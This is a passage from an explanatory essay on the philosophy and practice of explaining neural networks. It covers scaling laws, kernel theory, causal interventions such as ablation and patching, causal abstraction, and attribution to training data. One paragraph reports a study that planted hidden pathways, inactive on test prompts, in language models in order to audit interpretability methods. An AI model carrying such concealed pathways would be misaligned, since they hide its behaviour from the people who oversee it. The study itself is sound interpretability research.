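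The predicted losses differ by less than 3%, but the fits imply very different ratios of data to parameters. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so engineers with a fixed amount of compute must choose between a larger model and more data. In the original fit, doubling Chinchilla's data lowers the loss by 0.025, while doubling its parameters lowers it by only 0.018. The best ratio under that fit is therefore much higher than Chinchilla's, at about 70 tokens per parameter. In the later fit, either doubling lowers the loss by about 0.017, and the best ratio is about 20, which is what Chinchilla used.

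Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) also checked the recommended ratio in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*. They found that the sizes of the original models were ambiguous, differing by up to 15.2% depending on how one counts the parameters, but the best ratio stayed near 20 with each way of counting.

### How far scaling laws reach

Unlike an accidental generalisation, such as the one about the apples in a basket, a scaling law gives us reason to expect a particular result in the next case. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law to networks that analyse particle collisions, using only training runs that took fewer than 10^19 arithmetic operations. The law predicted the losses of five larger models with an average error of 0.26% and a maximum error of 0.66%.

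The exact form of the law is less certain. In the Chinchilla formula, the benefit of extra data doesn't depend on the size of the model. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, measured this and found that it does. The formula's errors are largest for small models with a lot of data and large models with very little. They propose

L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E,

which reduces to the Chinchilla formula when k is 1. They tested both formulas on models that were larger and trained on more data than any used in the fit. On their own training runs, the new formula cut the average error from 5.17% to 0.70%. On another group's runs the improvement was tiny, from 2.46% to 2.31%.

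The law also applies only to well-tuned networks. Before training, engineers choose settings called hyperparameters, such as the step size η. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried different numbers of hyperparameter settings for each size of model and kept the best. The law was not visible with 4 settings per size, was visible but imprecise with 64, and was accurate only with 256. The scaling law therefore describes the best network of each size that a thorough search can find. A carelessly tuned network's high loss doesn't refute the law, but the law doesn't explain that loss either.

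It is unclear how much scaling laws depend on the optimizer, the version of gradient descent used in training. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (Ramani and Jain, 2026) studies a simplified network in which only the last layer learns. The exponent for model size was about 0.12 with plain gradient descent and 0.31 with a method that rescales each step to suit the data. The paper leaves open whether large language models behave the same way. If they do, the advantage of a better optimizer would grow with model size.

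In *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026) trained language models with five optimizers and found that they couldn't tell whether the exponents depend on the optimizer by fitting a separate law to each. The fitted α ranged from 0.34 to 0.49, but the constants were very uncertain. For AdamW, the standard optimizer, A was 4,966 with an error of 4,612. Over a limited range of model sizes, a larger A and a larger α nearly cancel out, so very different pairs fit the same data. They therefore use the same exponents for every optimizer and give each optimizer two factors, one that multiplies the model size N and one that multiplies the amount of data D. A better optimizer then has the same effect as a larger model or more data.

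This uncertainty affects forecasts. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) fitted separate laws for AdamW and a newer optimizer, Muon, and these laws predict that Muon will fall behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters. But with 20 tokens per parameter, the predicted losses differ by only about 0.002, which is less than either law's error on the data used to fit it (0.005 and 0.003), so the predicted reversal could easily be noise.

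According to *InfoLaw* (2026), engineers who change the mixture of texts in the training data usually have to run more experiments and fit a new law. In the paper, a conventional law fitted to models with 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters predicted losses that were too low for larger models. The paper's alternative law accounts for the quality of the data and how often it is repeated, and it correctly predicted losses for mixtures not used to fit it.

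Most people care about whether a model can answer questions or write code, not about its loss, and these skills scale differently. *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) found that the best balance between model size and data differs between factual knowledge and code, even after correcting for the mixture of training data. Choosing unsuitable test text can change the recommended number of parameters by nearly 50%.

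Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Only 18 of them (39%) showed smooth, predictable improvement as the loss fell. On the others, performance got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear trend. The pattern could also depend on who ran the experiment. On a test of common-sense questions, one group's models showed a clean trend and another group's did not. Some of the irregularity comes from the measurements, since a trend can disappear when all the models have similar losses.

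Yet the 2026 paper by Lourie and colleagues relies on the finding that models trained on the same data have roughly equal abilities when their loss is equal, even if their architectures differ. The two findings are compatible, because two models with the same loss may be equally good at arithmetic while it may still be impossible to predict how good a model with a lower loss will be.

*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* counts scaling laws among the few frameworks in deep learning that make reliable predictions far beyond the existing data. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns that their exponents may not be universal and that even their form may be an artifact of how people fit them. Both assessments are fair. A scaling law holds across sizes, but only within one family of well-tuned models and one kind of data. Within that range, it can explain why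 a larger model has a lower loss than a smaller one. Researchers have mostly discovered the limits of that range when a law's predictions failed.

Nobody knows why loss follows a power law. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) reports that mathematicians have derived scaling laws rigorously for some shallow networks, but not for deep ones. The laws can still provide explanations, just as Galileo's law explained how particular bodies fall before Newton's laws explained Galileo's law.

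### Networks of infinite width

Theorists can derive much more about networks whose hidden layers are infinitely wide. Their main result starts from the fact that training a network on one input also changes its output for others. For a small step of gradient descent, the size of this side effect depends on a quantity called the neural tangent kernel:

K(x, x′) = the sum, over all weights w, of ∂f(x)/∂w · ∂f(x′)/∂w

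Here f(x) is the network's output for the input x. The kernel is large when the same weights affect both outputs in the same direction.

The two toy networks have different kernels, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) are similar inputs under Network A's kernel but not under Network B's. Suppose one small training step on (1, 0) raises the output for that input by 0.04. In Network A, the output for (0, 1) rises by 0.03, because both inputs activate the same hidden unit. In Network B it rises by only 0.01, because the two inputs activate different hidden units and share only the output bias. These figures assume that the slope of a ReLU at exactly zero is zero, as it is in most software.

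In a network of ordinary size, the kernel changes as the weights change. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe the conditions under which it stays fixed. The number of units in every hidden layer goes to infinity, and the random starting weights shrink in proportion to 1/√width. Each weight then moves by a negligible amount during training, but there are so many weights that the output still changes a great deal. If training also uses squared error and small steps, the trained network computes

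f(x) = f₀(x) + c₁·K(x, x₁) + … + cₙ·K(x, xₙ),

where f₀ is the function it computed before training, x₁ to xₙ are the training inputs, and the c's are numbers that linear regression can find. The network predicts the output for a new input from its similarity to each training input, and the architecture determines which inputs are similar.

This explains why the training of such networks can't get stuck at poor weights, because every local minimum of the error in linear regression is a global minimum. It also lets theorists calculate how well the networks will generalise and trace their preference for simple functions to the kernel. These results explain why training works, which a list of trained weights can't do.

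But most useful networks violate the assumptions. In the fixed-kernel limit, the hidden activations for a given input barely change from their random starting values, so the network never develops new features. Real networks do develop new features, and they often need less data than the kernel theory predicts.

Simon and colleagues trained a network with 200 hidden units to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the network's output by 30, its weights hardly changed, even though the loss fell. When they multiplied the output by 0.1, the weights grew and lined up with those of the smaller network's three units. Theorists call the first kind of training lazy and the second rich. The same network can train either way, so width alone doesn't determine whether the kernel result applies.

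Networks do learn features in another infinite-width limit, which scales the last layer by 1/width instead of 1/√width. Training in this limit doesn't reduce to a simple regression, but the limit led to a method that engineers use to choose a step size. They find a good step size on a narrow network, which takes less compute to train, and keep it for a much wider one.

The fixed-kernel result is general and exact, and its conditions are clear, but it does not apply to the networks people most want to understand. Fine-tuning a language model, which means training an already trained model a little further, may be an important exception, since Simon and colleagues cite evidence that it is close to lazy.

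### Attempts at a general theory

Simon and colleagues argue that results like these are the beginnings of a general theory, which they call learning mechanics. It would start from the equations of training and make quantitative predictions that experiments can test. It would mostly describe aggregate quantities, such as average loss, rather than individual weights.

One of their examples concerns the sharpness of the error, which is how quickly its slope changes in the direction where it changes fastest. The earlier training example for Network A, in which a weight w moves from −1 towards −2, shows why sharpness matters. The squared error is (2 + w)², and its slope, 2(2 + w), changes at a rate of 2, so the sharpness is 2. Each training step multiplies the distance between w and −2 by 1 − 2η, where η is the step size. With the example's step size of 0.1, the distance shrinks steadily. With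 a step size of 1, w jumps between −1 and −3 forever, and with a larger step size the jumps grow. In general, training on an error of this shape is stable only if the sharpness is below 2/η.

In real networks the sharpness changes during training. When researchers trained three architectures on a standard set of small images, it rose until it reached about 2/η and then stayed there. Theorists can explain why it stops rising. The weights begin to oscillate, and the oscillations push them towards flatter regions. Theorists can't yet explain why it rises, except in simplified networks. The pattern is clearest when every training step uses the whole dataset, which is not how engineers train large models. This law covers many networks and makes a precise prediction about new ones, but only for a particular way of training.

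Another candidate law is that different networks learn similar things. Image generators with quite different architectures produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. Researchers have also found similar internal activations in networks trained on different tasks, and even between image models and text models. But the amount of similarity depends heavily on how one measures it, and nobody has established which networks it occurs in, so it is not yet a law.

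Simon and colleagues expect their theory to fail for many small or hand-built networks. Networks A and B are both small and hand-built, so a general theory may not cover the simplest networks in this report.

### Does describing one network unify anything?

In Philip Kitcher's unificationist account, general theories are central to explanation because science explains by deriving many facts from a few patterns of argument. A pattern is an argument with blanks and instructions for filling them in. Newton's laws, with blanks for masses, positions, velocities and forces, form a pattern that covers planets, projectiles and tides.

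A set of patterns unifies better if it covers more phenomena with fewer patterns. The patterns must also be stringent, meaning that their instructions restrict what can fill the blanks. "All F are G, x is F, therefore x is G" fits almost any subject, so using it repeatedly unifies nothing.

Prasetya, in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, uses this account against Erasmus and colleagues. He agrees that the network that grades mammograms gives a stringent pattern, since only pixel values can go in its blanks. But the pattern covers only images of breasts, and every weight in the network adds another premise. A description of this network therefore unifies nothing, and Prasetya concludes that such networks have no unifying explanation. If he is right, complexity can make something less explainable, and the indefeasibility thesis is false.

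Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, reply that unification is a property of theories, not of single explanations. They admit that AI may not yet have a unifying theory like Newton's or Darwin's, but argue that it does have argument patterns that apply to many systems, such as gradient descent. They also point out that engineers use the mammogram network's architecture to sort other images into more than a thousand categories.

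Gradient descent is a good example because the same rule yields the weights of almost every modern network once the data, starting weights and error formula are filled in. Prasetya concedes that the weights would be less of a problem if they followed from a smaller set of principles. Reusing an architecture is a weaker example, because a design can be useful for many tasks without a single argument explaining how it performs them.

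Prasetya also seems to count premises inconsistently. In his Newtonian example, each planet's mass goes in a blank and doesn't count as a new pattern. If weights go in blanks too, the two rules used in the deduction for Network A cover every network made of the same kinds of units. The mammogram network then needs many more numbers than Network A, but no more patterns.

Erasmus and Brunet also reply, less convincingly, that a derivation from a less unified set of patterns is still an explanation but advances understanding less. But Kitcher compares sets of patterns in order to exclude bad derivations, such as deriving the height of a flagpole from the length of its shadow. If derivations from less unified sets also count as explanations, the comparison no longer excludes them.

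### Average loss and a single answer

Even a perfect scaling law would not explain why a model produced a particular answer. Suppose GPT-3, a language model from 2020, outputs that the capital of Switzerland is Geneva, and a scaling law has predicted its loss to three decimal places. The loss is an average over a huge number of tokens, and many combinations of right and wrong answers have the same average.

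Suppose one model gives the correct answers to two questions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another model gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Both models have an average loss of 1.20 on the two questions. A scaling law takes only the number of parameters and the amount of data as inputs, so it can't distinguish between them. The answer "Geneva" doesn't follow from the law, and the law doesn't give it a probability, so the law provides neither a DN nor an IS explanation of the answer.

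The Geneva example comes from a reader's comment on an online essay, *Deep neural networks are not opaque*. The essay summarises a textbook by Roberts, Yaida and Hanin, who start from infinitely wide networks and then calculate corrections for finite width. Their theory describes the range of networks that training could produce from different random starting weights. It predicts, for example, that a network will behave chaotically if it is too deep for its width. The reader asked how this would help anyone find out whether GPT-3 really had the wrong capital or was only pretending not to know the right one, and the essay's author conceded that the reader might be right. Simon and colleagues similarly expect that learning mechanics will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own.

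The theorem about XOR has no exceptions among the networks it covers, but it too leaves particular answers unexplained. It shows that a network without a hidden layer gets at least one of the four cases wrong, but it doesn't determine which one. For example, a network that outputs 1 only when x1 + x2 is above 0.5 fails only on (1, 1), while one that outputs 1 only when x1 − x2 is above 0.5 fails only on (0, 1). We have to look at a network's weights, or at how it got them, to explain why it failed on a particular case.

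## Causes of an output in the input and inside the network

A deduction from Network A's weights uses all nine of them, including those that made no difference to the output. A causal explanation should cite only what caused the output, whether something in the input or an activation inside the network. Philosophers disagree about what "caused" means, and the choice of account matters a great deal for networks.

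### Salmon, Lewis and Woodward

Salmon thought of causation as physical processes and their collisions, and he distinguished causal processes from others by whether they can carry a mark. A scratch made on a moving car travels on with the car. The car's shadow bends as it crosses a kerb but straightens again afterwards, so the shadow carries no mark and its successive positions are not a causal process. For Salmon, explaining an event means showing its place among causal processes and their collisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he regarded explanations as structures in the world, not descriptions of it.

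David Lewis held that explaining an event means giving some information about its causal history. The causal history of a car crash might include an icy road, a worn tyre and a drunk driver, and someone who mentions only the tyre has still partly explained the crash. Lewis analysed causation using counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if something had been different. One event depends on another if it would not have happened without the other, and a chain of such dependences links a cause to its effect. The causal history of a network's output includes the input, the activations that followed from it, and the training that set the weights.

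In Woodward's account, C causes E if an intervention on C would change E. The intervention must be surgical, meaning that it may affect E only through C. If a doctor gives patients a drug and a better diet at the same time, the intervention on the drug is not surgical, because the diet might cure them. Millière and Buckner (2024) apply this account to networks in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. They define X as a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, while all other variables stay fixed.

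Interventions deal with the cases that caused problems for the DN model. When Network A's first hidden unit outputs 2, we can deduce that the second outputs 1, but setting the first unit to 2 doesn't change the second. Overwriting the network's output doesn't move a switch on the staircase either. Michael Strevens removes irrelevant detail in another way. He starts with a deduction that follows the causal influences on an event, then deletes or weakens premises wherever the conclusion still follows. For the input (1, 0), this procedure would delete the three connection weights in Network A that could have had any value without changing the output.

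### Whether a computation has causes

Páez objects that causal talk about networks is "purely analogical", because everything in a network is mathematical. Units pass each other approximations of real numbers, which could not carry a mark in Salmon's sense. The computer running the network contains physical processes, but Páez thinks nobody could match them to the operations in the hidden layers. He cites Juan Durán's point that each run of an algorithm uses different physical elements of the machine.

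The objection works against Erasmus and colleagues, who apply Salmon's account by describing nodes that send signals along edges. A diagram of nodes and edges is not the process in space and time that Salmon's account requires. An explanation that met this requirement would describe charges moving through a chip, and would not help anyone understand how the network tells cats from dogs.

Páez thinks the counterfactual accounts of Lewis and Woodward suit networks better. Woodward's account requires only variables that someone can set and results that depend on them. An engineer can pause a program running Network A, overwrite the number that stands for the second hidden unit, and let the program continue. If the laptop then prints 2 where it would have printed 0, overwriting the number changed the output. Durán's point does not prevent this, because the software keeps track of which memory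 cells hold which number, and programmers rely on this whenever they debug.

This reply has to be about the running program and not only the function that the network computes. For inputs that aren't negative, Network A computes the same function as a program that adds the inputs to get a total s and returns the smaller of s and 2 − s. This program has no second hidden unit, so there is no fact about what it would return if somebody changed that unit. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) treat computational explanation as a kind of causal explanation, and they deny that a bare function is a computational model in the relevant sense. The models they require have variables and a rule that sets each variable from the others. The simplest intervention replaces one of these rules with a constant.

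Working out an intervention on paper is mathematics, like the deduction of Network A's output. It becomes a claim about causes when it concerns a machine that follows the rules. According to *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026), the machine's mechanisms must make systematic differences to its later states under intervention. Passing through a sequence that somebody can later match to a computation isn't enough. In a laptop running Network A, for example, changing the activation 1 changes the output 0. A film of a screen that shows the activations 2 and 1 and then the output 0 passes through the same sequence, but painting over the 1 in the film would not change the 0.

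### Changing one activation in Network A

On the input (1, 1), Network A's hidden activations are 2 and 1, and its output is 0. If we change only the second activation to 0, its value on the input (1, 0), the output becomes 2 − 2·0 = 2. The table compares this with other interventions on the same run.

| Intervention at (1, 1) | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 1 | 0 |
| Second unit takes its value at (1, 0) | 2, 0 | 2 |
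| First unit takes its value at (1, 0) | 1, 1 | −1 |
| Both units take their values at (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1 |
| x2 changes from 1 to 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |

Both hidden units are therefore causes of the output, and so is x2. The interventions also give the size of each effect. For example, lowering the second unit by 1 raises the output by 2. The last two rows agree because x2 affects the output only through the hidden units. These results causally explain why the output at (1, 1) was 0 and not 2. The second unit was active, and without its activity nothing would have offset the sum of the inputs.

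### Ablation and patching in larger networks

Researchers carry out the same operations on large networks. In an ablation, they switch a part off, for example by setting its activations to zero, and observe what the network can no longer do. Ablating Network A's second unit makes its answer for (1, 1) wrong and leaves the other three cases intact, so the unit's contribution is easy to see. Millière and Buckner explain that ablations of larger networks are harder to interpret because such networks often spread one feature over many units and use the same unit for several features. Removing a single unit therefore disturbs many things slightly.

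Activation patching is more precise, because it replaces an activation with a value from another run. Millière and Buckner illustrate it with a language model that completes sentences about capitals. The experimenter runs the model on "The capital of France is" and stores its activations, then runs it on "The capital of Germany is" and gets "Berlin". The experimenter then repeats the run on the sentence about Germany, but replaces one component's activation with the stored value from the sentence about France. If "Paris" becomes much more probable, that component carries information about the country, and the model uses it to choose the answer.

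A probe is a separate classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as the grammatical number of a noun, from a network's activations. A probe's success shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with a good enough instrument might work out from the ripples which word the letters spelled, but the pond doesn't use the word.

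Shauli Ravfogel and co-workers combined probes with interventions to study BERT, a language model that predicts missing words. They trained probes to detect whether a word was inside a relative clause. They then shifted BERT's activations for a missing verb to misrepresent whether the verb was inside such a clause, while changing as little else as possible. The effect on BERT's mistakes in choosing between singular and plural verbs indicated that it uses the boundaries of relative clauses to find the verb's subject.

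### When a simple causal model summarises a network

Patching can show that a component matters without showing what it computes. To find that out, researchers write a simple causal model, such as a short algorithm, and check whether interventions on the algorithm and on the network have matching effects. This approach, called causal abstraction, requires an alignment between the algorithm and the network. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) defines an alignment as a set of network units for each variable in the algorithm, plus a function that translates the activations of those units into a value of the variable.

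In one standard definition, an algorithm H is a faithful summary (a "constructive abstraction") of a network N if no unit belongs to more than one variable and, for every intervention i that the alignment can translate,

τ(Run(N with i)) = Run(H with ω(i)).

Here τ translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates an intervention on the network into one on the algorithm. In words, intervening on the network and then translating must give the same result as translating and then intervening on the algorithm. Researchers mostly test interchange interventions, which set a variable to the value it would have on another input. They report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of tests in which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

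We can summarize Network A with the algorithm "count the switches that are on, and output 1 if the count is 1". We align the count with the pair of hidden units, translating the activations (0, 0) as a count of 0, (1, 0) as 1, and (2, 1) as 2. If we set the hidden units to the values they take on any of the four binary inputs, the network's output matches the algorithm's, so the summary is faithful on those inputs. The same algorithm fails for Network B because its hidden activations are (0, 0) both when no switch is on and when two are, so no translation of them could recover the count.

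Another algorithm also describes Network A faithfully. It adds the inputs, checks whether both are 1, and subtracts 2 if they are. The sum corresponds to the first unit and the check to the second. Setting the check to "no" at (1, 1) makes the algorithm output 2, as the network does after the patch. A network can therefore implement more than one algorithm, and finding one match does not rule out others.

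The individual units of a trained network rarely correspond to the variables of an algorithm. In the hierarchical equality task, a network receives two pairs of objects and must determine whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or different in both. An obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. According to *Causal Abstraction* (2023), looking at the weights of a network trained on this task gives no insight into whether it implements the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues recount that experimenters found no match when they aligned the algorithm's variables with sets of units. They found one after rotating the coordinates of a hidden layer, so that each variable corresponded to particular directions in the layer's activations. Their method, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns the rotation by gradient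 descent while the network's weights stay fixed.

### What would have changed the decision

A bank's customer can't patch activations but may still want to know what would have led to a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed explanations that describe how a different input would have changed the output, for example "you would have received the loan if your income had been £5,000 higher". A program finds one by searching for an input close to the real one that produces a different output. Changing an input is an intervention, so this is a causal explanation in Woodward's account, although it treats everything inside the network as a single step.

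The toy networks show how little such an explanation can reveal about that step. Suppose an output of 0.5 or more turns the lamp on, and inputs can be any value from 0 to 1. For (1, 1), both networks output 0, so the lamp is off. With either network, the lamp would have been on if x2 had been 0.5, even though one network counts and the other compares.

The closest counterfactual also depends on how we measure distance. If we change as few inputs as possible, (1, 0.5) is a closest alternative for both networks. If we measure straight-line distance, Network A has a closer one at (0.75, 0.75), where its output is 0.5 and Network B's is 0. A bank could therefore give a customer several correct explanations that lead to different advice.

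These counterfactuals also hold only for the model. They change one entry on the application form and keep the others fixed, which the customer may be unable to do. Somebody who earns £5,000 more by changing jobs is also a new employee, which may count against them in the model. As Páez notes, Wachter and her co-authors wanted explanations to help people act as well as understand, and for this purpose it is a serious problem that people may be unable to change one entry alone.

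### Other parts can compensate for a removed part

Ablation assumes that removing a cause removes its effect, but philosophers have long known exceptions. One example is a pair of assassins with the same target, the second of whom will fire only if the first doesn't. The first assassin's shot kills the victim, who would have died even without it.

We can build such a backup into Network A. Let h2 be the second hidden unit's activation. We add a unit that computes ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1 − h2) and subtract twice its activation from the output. The backup stays at 0 whenever the network runs normally. If we ablate the second unit at (1, 1), the backup rises to 1 and the output remains 0, so the second unit appears to have no effect on the output. If we ablate it and also hold the backup at 0, the output rises to 2.

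In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), experimenters removed whole layers of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, from large language models. When they removed one such layer, a later one appeared to take over its function, although nobody had designed the models to do this. A layer's direct contribution to the output therefore predicted the damage from removing it much less well than the experimenters had expected.

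*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) examines individual attention heads in Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a million tokens of its training data. The experimenters replaced a head's output with its output on other text and compared the change in the final score with the head's direct contribution. To avoid measuring noise, they averaged over the 2% of tokens where that contribution was largest. For many heads in the later layers, the rest of the model compensated for the replacement, but not perfectly.

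An ablation that changes little is weak evidence that a part is idle, because other parts may compensate for its loss. One remedy, based on Woodward's definition of a direct cause, is to hold the other parts at their normal values during the ablation. This reveals such compensation, but it also blocks any influence that the part normally has through later layers. Experimenters therefore have to measure both the direct and the total effect, and in a network with many layers they can also choose many intermediate sets of parts to hold fixed.

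### Activations that never occur naturally

In the patched run of Network A, the hidden activations were 2 and 0. Each value can occur without patching, but no input produces both together, because the first unit reaches 2 only when the inputs add up to 2, and the second unit is then at 1. The output, 2, is also higher than any the network gives without patching.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that this is a general problem. For example, if a network's natural activations, plotted on two axes, fill a circle of radius r, then combining the horizontal coordinate of the rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of the topmost point gives a point r√2 from the centre, outside the circle. The only shapes that avoid this are boxes with sides parallel to the axes. They also compared natural and altered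 activations for three common methods, including a version of DAS, and found that the altered activations departed from the natural distribution in all three.

An intervention can produce activations that no natural input would. This can be harmless if later layers aren't affected by the difference, but it can also produce the expected result through a mechanism the network doesn't use on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues construct a small ReLU network that sorts inputs into classes A and B, and add the average difference between the classes to the activations for B. The decision flips to A, but for one of the two class-B inputs it flips only because of a hidden unit that is inactive for every natural input of either class.

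Whether this matters depends on what the experimenter wants to claim. The patch in Network A supports the claim that the output falls by 2 for each unit of activation in the second hidden unit, but not the claim that the network sometimes outputs 2.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how often experimenters' interventions produce the expected output through the wrong mechanism. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so the models behaved as before. Liu and Chen then ran about 1.4 million interventions in 928 configurations, and could switch the pathways off to see which interventions had depended on them. In a task about "he" and "she", they trained distributed alignment search (DAS) on models whose planted pathways pushed individual units outside their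 normal ranges. In 81% to 100% of the successful DAS interventions, more than half of the effect came from a planted pathway.

The results for unmodified models were more reassuring. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on units working outside their normal ranges. The figure was about 30% for Qwen2.5-7B in one test of subject-verb agreement, where Liu and Chen had barred the search from the directions most likely to carry the genuine signal. They also planted pathways that kept every unit within its normal range and made only the combination unnatural. On the three larger models, the same kind of check often detected these pathways at a rate close to chance, so the low figures don't rule out such pathways in unmodified models.

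### Matching any network to any algorithm

DAS searches for an algorithm's variables only in rotations of a network's activations. Causal abstraction doesn't require this restriction, and a network might well store information in a more complicated form. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the mapping from activations to variables is unrestricted, every network that meets a few conditions implements every algorithm for its task.

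The conditions are mild for large networks. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Different inputs must produce different activations in every layer, and each layer must be able to produce every output. The network must also be large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order, and it must solve the task. Because the activations identify the input, an unrestricted mapping can in effect look up the input, compute the algorithm's output after an intervention, and select activations that lead to that output. The mapping then performs the computation that the experimenter attributes to the network.

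The theorem doesn't apply to Networks A and B because they discard information. Network A has the same hidden activations for (1, 0) and (0, 1), so no mapping of its hidden layer, however complicated, could recover which switch was on. An algorithm that requires this information can't match Network A.

The experiments went further than the theorem. In the hierarchical equality task, Sutter and colleagues used neural networks as flexible mappings and reached an interchange intervention accuracy above 80% on small networks with random weights. They also tested Pythia language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". With random weights, the models can't do this task, yet the mappings matched them to an algorithm for it with 100% accuracy. The test clearly fails here, because a network with random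 weights has learned no algorithm for identifying people in sentences.

Accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in the mapping's training sentences. Geiger and colleagues base their reply on this kind of generalisation. They accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some mapping can find in it, since the mapping provides control over the output. But they deny that every such algorithm explains the network's behaviour, because a good explanation should predict what the network will do on new inputs, and there is no reason to expect a contrived mapping to do so. They cite work in which variables found with linear mappings helped predict how models would behave on altered versions of a task.

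On this reply, matching interventions are not enough for an explanation. The reply also depends heavily on the choice of mapping, and even simple mappings can mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested Pythia-1B for an absurd rule that English uses a singular verb after a masculine subject and a plural verb after a feminine one. With a linear mapping only slightly more flexible than a rotation, they found a "feature" that controlled the verb as the rule requires. The mapping had combined two unrelated directions, one that separates masculine from feminine subjects and one that pushes the model towards singular or plural verbs.

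The same thing happened with a plausible rule. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens, and researchers had proposed that language models do so too. *Parasite Features* reports a carry variable in Llama-3.1-8B that passed the intervention test. Removing the two directions that the mapping had used only lowered the model's accuracy on two-digit sums from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly needed them. As the paper notes, compensation by other parts of the model could also explain such a small drop. But the model's normal activations varied along one direction while its answers responded to another at right angles to it, as with the absurd rule.

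### Grimsley's argument from complexity

In *Causal and Non-Causal Explanations of Artificial Intelligence*, Grimsley argues that deep networks are too complex to explain causally at all. A causal explanation requires a pattern of counterfactual dependence, and finding that pattern requires surgical interventions. Grimsley thinks each unit's value in a deep network is so entangled with the others that a surgical intervention on it is "likely to be impossible".

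Grimsley's main examples are experiments on attention weights, which determine how much a network draws on each part of its input. Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights of a network that rates film reviews so that a word like "was" seemed important instead of "waste", and the rating stayed the same. Serrano and Smith deleted many of the highest attention weights, and the output again stayed the same. Both pairs concluded that attention weights don't explain the output. Grimsley agrees but adds that they had not held the rest of the network fixed, and that doing so is impossible.

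But an engineer can set a unit's value without disentangling the unit from anything, because the program computes that value from earlier units and the engineer overwrites the result. The earlier units keep their values, and any change in later units is part of the effect. This intervention is as surgical in a network with a billion units as in Network A, and far more surgical than most interventions in medicine. The attention experiments were also informative interventions, because they showed that the outputs did not depend on the attention weights in the way people had assumed.

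Grimsley also argues from definitions that a non-interpretable network has no causal explanation, because calling a system non-interpretable means that nobody can establish a pattern of counterfactual dependence for it. This may be true, but it doesn't establish that deep networks are non-interpretable. Researchers found the role of relative clauses in BERT by intervening on the network, though nobody could read it from the weights.

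Complexity limits how much of the pattern anyone can test. A layer of 1,000 units contains 499,500 pairs and about 10^301 possible groups, and backups make it unreliable to test units only one at a time. Researchers must therefore guess which groups or directions to change, and the carry variable shows that a plausible but wrong guess can pass the tests. Grimsley is therefore right that nobody could take in a complete account of the causal relations among the nodes of a large network. But neither Lewis nor Woodward requires a complete account, so the worn tyre explains part of the crash even if nobody lists the other causes.

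## Causes of an output in the training data

The last section covered causes that act while the network computes its output. Earlier causes include the training examples and the engineers' choices that shaped the weights. Training-data attribution is the search for causes among the examples. The basic question is how an output would have differed if the engineers had left out a given example and retrained the network.

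In the earlier illustration of training, one of Network A's weights moved from −1 to −2, and only the training example (1, 1) affected it. Without that example, the weight would have stayed at −1, and the network would output 1 for (1, 1) instead of 0.

### Leaving out one of three examples

Nobody can retrain a large network once for every example, so researchers estimate the result. A model with a single weight shows how. Suppose we fit y = wx to the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 4) by least squares, choosing the w that makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible:

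w = (sum of x·y) / (sum of x²) = (1 + 4 + 4) / (1 + 4 + 1) = 1.5

The model predicts 4.5 at x = 3. Without the training example (1, 4), w is 5/5 = 1 and the prediction is 3, a change of −1.5.

An influence function estimates this change without a second fit. Let s be the importance of (1, 4), where 1 means that it counts fully and 0 means that we leave it out. Then

w(s) = (5 + 4s) / (5 + s), with slope 15 / (5 + s)².

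At s = 1 the slope is 15/36, or about 0.417. If it stayed constant down to s = 0, w would fall by 0.417 and the prediction by three times that, an estimated change of −1.25. This estimate is too small in magnitude because the slope rises to 0.6 as s falls to 0.

In a model with many weights, the same estimate is

change in output ≈ ∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ,

where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights and ∇ℓ is the gradient of the left-out example's error. H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the total error, which measures how sharply that error curves. Here the three quantities are 3, 12 and −5, and 3 × (−5)/12 = −1.25. The two remaining examples have a curvature of only 10, and using 10 instead of 12 gives exactly −1.5.

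| Example left out | True change at x = 3 | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | +0.3 | +0.25 |
| (2, 2) | +3 | +1 |
| (1, 4) | −1.5 | −1.25 |

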